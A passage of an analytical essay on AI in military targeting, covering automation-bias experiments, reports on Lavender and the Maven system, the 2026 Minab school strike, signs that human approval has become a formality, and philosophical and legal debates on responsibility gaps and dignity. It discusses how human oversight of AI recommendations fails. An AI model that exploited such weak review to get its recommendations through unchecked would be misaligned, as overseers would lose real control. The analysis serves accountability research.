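People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Skill at the task mattered about as much. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched over 25 per cent of the time when the AI advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Telling people that the AI had undergone "extensive testing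 and training", rather than that it was still being tested, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

The figure for experts is the least certain, because few participants scored near the top of the scale. Switching also measures reliance, not error, since good advice can lead someone to correct a wrong answer. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. About half of these were improvements for people with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent for people with a lot.

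*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants judged whether images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and then a robot gave an opinion that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

The participants were not trained crews, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 involved serving personnel and recent software, but the published results concern the speed and quality of plans, not how often an officer accepted a bad one. A more useful experiment would give officers a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch when given 20 seconds and when given 20 minutes.

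Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The nine-country results give this some support. Patriot's history is a reason for caution, because its apparent success in 1991 increased the Army's trust in it. Operators probably learn more from seeing a system fail than from using it for years without incident.

### Lavender

A decision-support system keeps a human in the loop by design, because a person makes the formal decision. How much that person actually decides depends on how they review the system's output.

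In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and approved wide use of the results. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

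If the error rate held across all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male would catch only the women among them. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and their account may describe some units or weeks better than others. But several of them described their own work in similar terms, and their testimony deserves considerable weight. The army's reply describes the required procedure but does not establish how long analysts spent on it.

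### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven includes Grok, a language model from one of Elon Musk's companies, according to a US government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Maven's components can change, so an officer who has learned how one model behaves may not know how its replacement will behave.

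With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, although this interval is sometimes taken as the time people had to review each target. Several targets can be under review at once, so each review could take longer than 86 seconds.

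The time available to review each target depends on how many teams work in parallel and when they start. Fifty teams working around the clock could each spend 72 minutes on a target, while five teams would have about 7 minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. If they had already approved 800 of the 1,000, 50 teams would have had six hours for each of the remaining 200. Early approval is risky, though, because the information behind it gets older.

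An investigator can still use the number of targets to calculate the amount of review work. A thousand reviews of 30 minutes each take 500 hours. If the staff lists include too few qualified people to work those hours, some reviews were shorter or did not happen.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review target packages is "exceedingly small". This is a well-informed outside expert's judgment rather than a measurement, and no public log shows how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

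### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and early ones were higher. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that a US "targeting error" had killed at least 175 people.

O'Connor wrote in November that several news organisations had since cited US officials who confirmed American involvement and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cites reports that the military thought it was hitting a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’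 led to the Minab school strike*).

According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, a Bloomberg investigation reported a rushed targeting process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. That would not necessarily mean the software malfunctioned. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, a program that proposes it as a target is working as designed. GZERO Media warns that people now blame AI for mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it.

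The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the United States holds the logs that could establish what part the software played.

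It is therefore unclear whether Maven picked the site or passed on an entry that a person had nominated. It is also not publicly known who approved the strike, how long they took, whether the warnings reached them, or whether their screen showed how old the intelligence was. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes). He is probably right, but we would still know very little about what that person could notice.

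If the reported account is correct, the reviewer mainly lacked independent information. A recent image and a colleague assigned to look for civilians would have been much more likely to save the school than more time with the same record, which might not have been enough.

### When people do worse than machines

People also make terrible mistakes without AI, but "human error" can be a hasty verdict when they are working with a confusing machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, while *Machine Failing* partly blames flaws in software development. It makes a similar point about the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the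 navigation software.

The evidence for automation is better in missile defence. Hawley accepts that defending against large salvoes of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because people who insist on approving each step could be overwhelmed. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little warning of a ballistic missile to obtain permission, so this practically removed Patriot from the war, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

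Supervision can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations to attack, of which 50 are wrong. An officer catches 30 of the 50 but also rejects 40 of the 950 good ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 60, but attacks on the wrong people or objects fall from 50 to 20. This is an excellent trade for a planned strike on a building, since the force can usually come back to a target it missed. It may be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, because rejecting a good recommendation can let a missile through.

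Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. This is a good argument for assessing every strike, but the assessment comes too late for anyone that strike has already harmed.

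Better training helps, but slowly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and the Army has tried to teach this since 2003. Its Patriot courses now include cases like the two accidents and show trainees how to question a classification. Hawley found in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

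### Signs that approval has become a formality

An inspector can look for most of these signs in logs, staff lists and the software itself.

- Reviewers refuse far fewer proposals than they should. If a sample check finds 10 per cent wrong, attentive reviewers would refuse about ten in every hundred. A short run of approvals proves nothing when errors are rare: at an error rate of 1 per cent, a perfect reviewer would approve 50 in a row about 60 per cent of the time.
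- Reviews take the same time whatever the target. A shed in the desert and a building beside a clinic both get 20 seconds.
- The reviewer's screen shows only the material that the software used, or leaves out its date.
- A strike goes ahead if nobody answers.
- Approval takes one click, while refusal takes a written explanation and a call to a superior.
- Refused targets reappear in the queue without new evidence until somebody accepts them.
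- Operators cannot say which mode the system is in, or give different answers about what "ready" will do.
- Nobody plants false targets in exercises to see who catches them.
- The daily briefing reports the number of targets struck, but nobody goes back to find out what was hit.
- When the software fails, the work stops, because no one on the shift remembers how to do it by hand.

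## Assigning responsibility for a choice no person made

After a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators may find that the operator followed the rules, the supervisor had no way to notice the error, and the software worked as its designers intended. Some philosophers argue that in such cases nobody can fairly take the blame, and they call this a responsibility gap. The claim is hard to judge because "responsible" can mean several things:

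- Moral blame means that a person acted badly and has no good excuse. Someone who does not deserve blame may still be answerable, which means owing an explanation and perhaps an apology.
- Criminal guilt means that a person did something the law forbids, in the state of mind the law requires.
- Command responsibility is the criminal liability of superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.
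- State responsibility means that a state has broken an international obligation and owes reparation.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) made the argument about learning machines in general, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied it to weapons.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they could control or foresee it.
2. A machine that learns in use does things that its makers and users neither control nor foresee.
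3. So does a machine that makes its own choices, for example about what to attack.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame a machine.
5. Therefore, when such a machine does wrong, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Premise 2 depends on the machine learning, and premise 3 depends on it choosing its own means. The argument needs only one of these two premises. Premises 1 and 4 depend on neither feature, and apply to a landmine as much as to a learning drone.

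Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with a note of how difficult each stretch was. It later uses these notes to choose a path and drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading data itself. Matthias weakens the argument by conceding that the maker of a learning machine might still be responsible for selling it without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

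Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It would be hard to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, or the commander, who did not make the decision. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. But an army would have as much reason to grieve for a machine like that as for a soldier, so sending the machine instead would gain the army nothing. Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, out of respect for the dead and their relatives, and concludes that using such autonomous weapons would be unethical.

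The aircraft in this example has goals of its own, which is far more than selecting a route or matching a picture. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the commander is responsible for them. The Harpy and a munition with a frozen recogniser still fit that description. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for weapons now in service than for the machine Sparrow had in mind.

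### Answering for a risk

A commander can control a risk without controlling the particular strike. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers an officer who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The officer does not control which targets it attacks, but does control whether it attacks anything. Himmelreich compares the officer with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the machine picked the victim.

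Most commanders have better intentions than that killer, so Himmelreich also describes the head of a mountain rescue service who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The attempt fails and a ranger dies. The head may deserve no blame if the risk was worth taking, but still has to explain the decision.

Similarly, a commander can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the instance. The munition described earlier has a 63 per cent chance of mistaking at least one civilian vehicle for an army lorry in a single wide search. Over ten such missions, the chance of at least one such mistake is more than 99.99 per cent if the errors are independent. Nobody can predict which vehicle will be misidentified or when, but anyone who orders ten missions knowing these figures has effectively accepted that there will be a false match.

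Himmelreich goes too far in suggesting that commanders are likely to foresee enough because everyone knows that mistakes happen. That reasoning would make them equally answerable for a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-million risk. A fair judgement depends on what the commander knew, or should have found out, about the size of the risk in the actual conditions. If nobody tested the weapon in those conditions, much of the responsibility moves to the people who released it.

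Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery, where the officer who fires accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He objected that the comparison treats autonomy as mere unpredictability, although armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. But a weapon can be reliable on average and still fail unpredictably. A drone may hit the right lorry more often than a gun does, while its rare mistakes may make less sense to the crew.

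### Dividing responsibility among several people

Sparrow rules out the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time, which leaves open the possibility that several people may each be responsible for part of what went wrong. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain that responsibility for bridges is already divided this way. A public authority sets the required strength, engineers build to it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses, investigators ask who failed in their duty.

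For weapons, the authority would set a required level of reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions. The standard might accept one attack on a civilian for every 100 attacks on combatants. Simpson and Müller argue that if everyone has done their duty, nobody is to blame for the remaining civilian deaths, though somebody may still owe compensation. They accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

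They would permit the weapon only if it exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as is technically feasible. The comparison has to cover the whole war. If a drone halves the civilian deaths per attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half. Nobody has good public figures for either side of this comparison, so the test is currently hard to apply.

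Dividing the work among many people may also leave each with a share of responsibility so small that nobody feels it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a related mathematical result by Braham and van Hees. For certain group decisions, a procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility must give one person the whole decision. An army is not a voting procedure, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a useful warning of this risk.

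### Sparrow's child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes choices that a commander cannot fully control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Similarly, a machine might be too independent for its commander to be responsible for its choices, yet unable to bear that responsibility itself.

The comparison with a child soldier holds up to that point, but it does not show that nobody is responsible, because we blame the adults who armed the child. Simpson and Müller's example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and sent them to kill. He is responsible whether or not he chose each victim, because giving a dangerous task to someone who cannot do it competently is itself wrong.

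Simpson and Müller accept that a child's act can leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for the death. A weapon would resemble this case only if it did something that the people who built, tested and armed it had no reason to expect, a condition that is hard to meet when the machine's purpose is to kill.

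### Three versions of one strike

An army sends an armed drone along a road to destroy the fuel tankers that supply enemy tanks. The drone hits a milk tanker and kills the driver.

In the first version, a fixed rule allows the drone to attack any tanker between 23:00 and 04:00, when a curfew keeps civilian lorries off the road. The programmer forgot about summer time, so the drone stays armed until 05:00, and the milk tanker passes at 04:20.

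In the second version, a frozen model decides which tankers to attack. Its developers collected their pictures in a region without dairies, and the model gives the unfamiliar milk tanker a high score as a fuel tanker.

In the third version, the developers did include milk tankers, and the model rejected them in tests. But it keeps learning in use, and it counts a large fire after a strike as proof that the target carried fuel. It has hit a few ordinary lorries by mistake, and their own diesel burned. After forty strikes, its score for milk tankers has risen above the attack threshold.

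| | Fixed rule | Frozen model | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | At fault if ordinary care would have caught the clock error | At fault for not reporting what the pictures lacked | At fault for treating fire as proof of fuel |
| Tester | At fault, because a clock change is a routine test | At fault if the army planned to use the drone near farms and no test included farm vehicles | At fault for testing the first model but not how it would change |
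| Commander | Answerable, but blameless without a warning or other reason to doubt the hours | To blame if the test report excluded farmland, otherwise answerable for the risk | To blame for knowingly sending out a changed model without a new test |
| Operator | To blame only for ignoring a display that showed the drone still armed | To blame only if the camera showed a milk tanker in time to stop the strike | To blame only for failing to report or stop earlier errors |
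| State | Answers for a force that skipped a routine check | Answers for accepting the drone without suitable tests | Answers for letting a weapon change without review |

In the first version, an investigator can find the error in the code. The programmer's fault is small compared with its result, since almost everyone who writes software makes such mistakes. Armies employ testers for this reason, and the tester's failure may be worse. The commander also has to explain why anyone trusted a curfew to keep civilians away, because a driver who breaks a curfew is still a civilian.

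The frozen model gives the best example of a death for which nobody may be to blame. Suppose the developers used a wide range of pictures and the testers tried every vehicle known in the area, but a dairy opened there the week before with tankers of a new design, and the system killed the driver of one. The commander would still owe the driver's family an explanation, but it might be unfair to blame anyone. This can happen without the model learning in use, so premise 2 covers only some of the difficult cases.

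Online learning looks most like the case Matthias had in mind, because nobody wrote or approved a model that attacks milk tankers. But someone chose fire as the signal to learn from, and someone let the updates take effect without a check. An engineer could have foreseen that burning diesel would make fire an unreliable signal, even without guessing that the model would attack milk tankers. A real responsibility gap would exist only if experts had tested and limited the learning process well, and it still changed in a way none of them could have expected.

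Even when no person selected the target, the army chose to let the weapon learn in use. Matthias argues that society cannot do without machines that learn this way. His claim is plausible for lifts that must adapt to changing crowds, but much less plausible for target recognition, since armed forces can retrain models between missions.

None of the three drones makes its own plans. If the drone had also planned its own route past the enemy's air defences, the table would hardly change, because the mistake was in identifying the lorry. Planning would matter more if the planner caused the wrong, for instance by selecting a strike on a tanker beside a crowded market because that option scored highest. Investigators would then want to know who set the weight the planner gave to civilian lives.

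### Criminal guilt and command responsibility

Few of the people in these versions would be guilty of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so a forgotten clock change would not be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, which would make it easier to convict a commander who knew the drone was hitting ordinary lorries and kept sending it out.

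Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that victims are left without justice when no person made the choice that harmed them. A machine has no criminal intent, and international courts generally try only human beings. People who deploy a fully autonomous weapon would be directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime with it.

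Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility does not solve the problem, for four reasons. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know, which is difficult when the weapon is unpredictable. The commander must also have been able to prevent or punish the crime, but a fast weapon may leave no time to intervene, and punishing a machine is pointless. The commander must have had effective control of the weapon, and losing the radio link could end that control.

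Human Rights Watch compares the weapon with a soldier, whom a court can still try for a crime committed without warning. A machine could repeat such an act several times before anyone had enough information to be liable for failing to stop it.

One reply is that the commander's subordinates are the people who launch the weapon, not the weapon itself. If they knowingly fire it into a crowd, the commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their crime. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the articles of Additional Protocol I on commanders' duties and failures to act, and notes that CCW states have affirmed that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Human Rights Watch answers that calling the machine a weapon does not help assign responsibility if its operator could not foresee the harm.

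That answer is correct, but it also applies to human mistakes. A soldier who honestly mistakes a milk tanker for a fuel tanker is probably not a war criminal either. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed the rules for self-defence. The fair comparison is therefore between a machine's error and a person's, and criminal law often leaves both unpunished. The difference is greater for acts that would be deliberate crimes if a person did them, such as bombing the surrendering soldiers. A court could convict a pilot who did this on purpose, but there may be no equivalent defendant if a machine does it.

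Another proposed reply is that commanders who know a weapon's documented abilities "should have known" what it would do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies this standard to military commanders. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) rejects this reply because a system working at machine speed may give no warning before the harm. The objection is strong for a first error but weakens as errors recur, because commanders who have received reports of wrong strikes have a reason to investigate. If they launch the weapon again without investigating, they are in a much worse legal position.

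Lawsuits offer victims little help, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch explains that the government is immune from claims about wartime combat, policy choices and events abroad. Contractors are often protected too, if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Even without these immunities, a victim's family would struggle to prove a defect. The law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths, so a death alone does not show that a weapon malfunctioned.

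Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the governments that raised the accountability gap at the UN that year. The argument makes a good case for clearer duties and for restricting weapons whose behavior nobody can predict, but a weaker case for banning every weapon that selects targets, because many of the obstacles to accountability it describes also protect people who use ordinary weapons badly.

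### Why a state may owe reparation

A state can be responsible even if no individual committed a crime. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the acts of a state's organs, including its army, count as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that this is enough to make the state responsible for an authorised attack, without proof that it controlled the weapon's particular choice.

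Under most rules of international humanitarian law, a state can be in breach without proof that anyone had a guilty mind. Both the state and those who plan an attack have a duty to take feasible precautions. In the first milk tanker case, the programmer may have assumed that the tester would check the clock, while the tester assumed that the programmer had. Neither committed a crime, but the army as a whole could easily have checked it. Under Additional Protocol I, a party that breaks the rules is liable to pay compensation "if the case demands" and is responsible for all acts of its forces.

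A civilian death is not always a breach, and the state may legally owe nothing if the army took every feasible precaution before an honest mistake. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold states responsible for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual has criminal intent. Such a scheme could help in the case of the new dairy, though Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to pay without proof of fault.

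It can also be hard to make a state pay. US courts dismissed claims by relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. Human Rights Watch accepts that state responsibility is relatively easy to assign but objects that it does not punish or deter the individuals involved. This objection is correct, and it is a reason to pursue both state and individual responsibility.

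### Records and duties that would narrow the gap

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation to the public, or nobody who is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. The replies above mostly concern blame. Armed forces can do more about the other three gaps by giving named people specific duties before a weapon enters service.

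| Who | Duty | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Official who approves the weapon | Set an acceptable error rate and the conditions of use | A signed decision, with the evidence behind it |
| Programmer | Report what the training data lacks and what can change after delivery | A list of known limits for each version |
| Tester | Test the version that units will use, in similar conditions | Results, and the conditions left untested |
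| Person who approves updates | Compare each new version with the last one reviewed | A stored copy of the model before every mission |
| Commander | Keep the mission within the tested conditions | Reasons for the attack, its limits and the expected civilian harm |
| Operator | Stop the attack if something looks wrong, and report errors | Mode, warnings and the time available to respond |

In the online-learning case, investigators could test each stored model on the milk tanker, find the update that pushed the tanker's score past the threshold, and ask who approved it. The army should also promptly send reports of mistaken strikes to every unit with the same weapon. That would shorten the period in which commanders can truthfully say they had no warning.

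A signature should make people answerable for their own duty, not guilty of whatever the weapon does. Otherwise the army would punish officers for things beyond their control, which is the injustice Sparrow feared. But the opposite danger, that people avoid responsibility they should bear, is probably more common. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may use machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement.

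*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher John Danaher's argument that such gaps can be desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. This may help the officer, but the dead driver's family would be worse off.

Records help outsiders only if somebody releases them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home. The findings on the Minab school strike, for example, remain unreleased. An investigator outside the chain of command should therefore receive a copy of the logs soon after any suspected wrongful strike. The state should compensate the victims' families without waiting for a finding of fault, and continue investigating after it pays.

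## Judging whether a machine may make the choice to kill

Many people would object to letting a weapon choose whom to kill even if an army had tested it thoroughly, set sensible limits on it, and made named people answer for its errors. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that this objection comes before all the others, because if it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, no level of technical competence can justify it. Others argue that armies may have a duty to use a machine that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do.

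### Engineering autonomy and moral autonomy

Philosophers usually take autonomy to be the capacity to act on reasons that one can examine, endorse and answer for, which is more than selecting a course of action. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reviews eight meanings of the word and finds most of them irrelevant to morality. A tornado, for instance, moves without human help, but nobody considers it a moral agent.

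A pilot ordered to bomb a column of soldiers may see that they are surrendering, refuse, and later defend the refusal before a court. An automated planner might also spare the column, because somebody gave attacks on surrendering soldiers a very low score. The soldiers survive either way, but the planner has no way to reject its scoring function as unjust, as the pilot could reject an order he judged to be wrong.

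Véliz makes the same point with a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. The robot is following an instruction and has no idea what aching arms feel like, so the stranger's aching arms are not a reason for it to help. Véliz adds that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That described most software fairly in 2021, but it no longer works as a test, because an officer can now type an objection to a language-model agent, and the agent may revise its plan or decline the task. This shows that the agent's output depends on the argument, but not that the agent endorses it.

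Véliz's main claim is that moral understanding requires sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, because a being that has never felt anything cannot grasp what it means to hurt someone. The claim is plausible but hard to prove. It would be a poor basis for a procurement rule because nobody has a reliable test for sentience in a machine.

### Whether choosing makes a machine an agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a much lower bar. They require three properties:

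- interactivity, which means responding to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy, which means changing state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, which means changing the rules by which the state changes.

An agent of this kind is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality".

Their "autonomy" is a third, weak sense of the word, since it requires only that a system can change state without a stimulus. A mine with a timer that disarms it after 30 days meets this criterion. Adaptability is harder to achieve because the system must change its own rules. An email filter that learns from its user does this, but a planner with a frozen model does not, even if it compares a thousand routes. On this minimal view, learning may make a machine an agent, but choosing among courses of action does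 not.

The answer also depends on what an observer can see. Menace, a machine built in 1961 from about 300 matchboxes, learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator removed the beads Menace had played after a defeat and added more of them after a win. Somebody who watches many games sees its play change, while somebody who can look into the boxes sees one fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it, so Menace is an agent for the first observer but not for the second.

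A drone that updates its own risk estimates would be in the same position. The enemy might see it as an agent, while the drone's engineers see a fixed procedure. This makes the minimal view useless for deciding whether a drone may kill, but the view still lets investigators identify a machine as the source of a wrong, and repair or scrap it, without claiming that it deserves blame.

Demanding views require more than the ability to choose. Himma notes in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that dogs and people both act, while trees do not, but only people deliberate on reasons. Véliz discusses a scale by the philosopher James Moor that is more useful for weapons. The first level covers machines whose actions only have ethical consequences, including every landmine. The second covers machines that people designed with ethics in mind, such as a drone with a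 list of hospitals it must avoid. The third covers machines that can identify an ethical problem and work out an answer, and the fourth covers beings that also have consciousness and free will. Véliz argues that the top two levels are the same, because nothing can recognise an ethical problem without feeling. No weapon known to be in service gets beyond the second level.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* considers a different approach, in which agency belongs to people and machines working together. It quotes a 2012 Defense Science Board report, according to which no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This approach describes most armed forces well, but it does not settle the moral question of whether a machine may make the choice to kill, because a team of people and machines can be organised so that nobody in it thinks about a particular death.

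### Dignity and the missing decision

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) proposes that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life "in each and every use of force". Under this standard, even a person in the loop must have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds, as some Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, would not meet this standard.

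Heyns similarly argues that somebody has to decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost, and that a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and cannot die. Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points.

These claims combine two ideas. According to *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018), a report for the Böll Foundation separates them. The first is that people who kill have a duty to base the act on their own judgement, and the second is that the people they kill have a right to appeal to an enemy's humanity. The second idea fits a checkpoint, where a soldier can see a driver raise both hands. It fits much less well when a bomber attacks from several kilometres up, because nobody on the ground can appeal to the crew.

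The best reply to the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who shells a map reference does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sharkey, who supports a ban, accepts that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

Asaro and Heyns can accept part of this reply. Asaro treats mines as precursors of the weapons a ban should cover, and Heyns thinks that leaving life and death to something without morality was among the reasons for banning mines. On their view, the comparison with mines shows that the problem is old. Artillery is a harder case for them, because few people want to ban it. To distinguish it, they need to argue that the gunner chose a particular place and moment for a reason that applied there, while a crew that sends a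 munition to search a valley for an hour has decided much less. But the difference is one of degree, and a short search of a small area comes close to the artillery case.

The demand for an individual decision to kill is much stronger in policing than on a battlefield. Police may generally kill only to stop a serious threat from a particular person, so they have to judge that person's conduct. In war, the law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns's description of unmanned force as an "affront to human dignity", but that phrase referred to law enforcement.

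*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls the view that dignity requires a ban "Prohibitionism", and leaves open whether some autonomous weapons could meet a basic standard of respect. The argument from dignity is a good reason not to let machines select people as targets and to keep human decisions close in time and place to the attack, but it is no reason to forbid a ship's gun from shooting down a missile, which has nobody aboard.

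### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Part of the second objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. Asaro illustrates this with civilians who take a direct part in hostilities and so lose their protection from attack. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is designed to help one side and hurt the other. A man digging beside a road at dusk may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and he may be doing it willingly or because someone has threatened his family. A programmer can write down the three conditions, but unlike the rules of chess, which settle every position, they can't be applied without understanding what the man is doing and why.

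Proportionality raises the same difficulty. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack there. An automated planner can solve the easy problem if its predictions are good. It can produce an answer to the hard one only if someone has already assigned numerical values to a child's life and to the target.

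The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have developed the objection further, pointing out that even theories with firm principles, such as those of Kant and Mill, need judgement to apply them. Trained software has weakened this part of the case, because a network could learn to imitate the decisions of experienced officers without anyone writing down a complete list of rules. Testing the network would still be very hard. If experienced officers disagree about a third of the cases, testers have no agreed answers to mark it against in those cases, which are the ones that most need judgement.

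Their other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the law of war perfectly but is unmoved by moral reasons, and a racist soldier who fights out of hatred but kills only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and more so if a government recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can never act for the right reasons.

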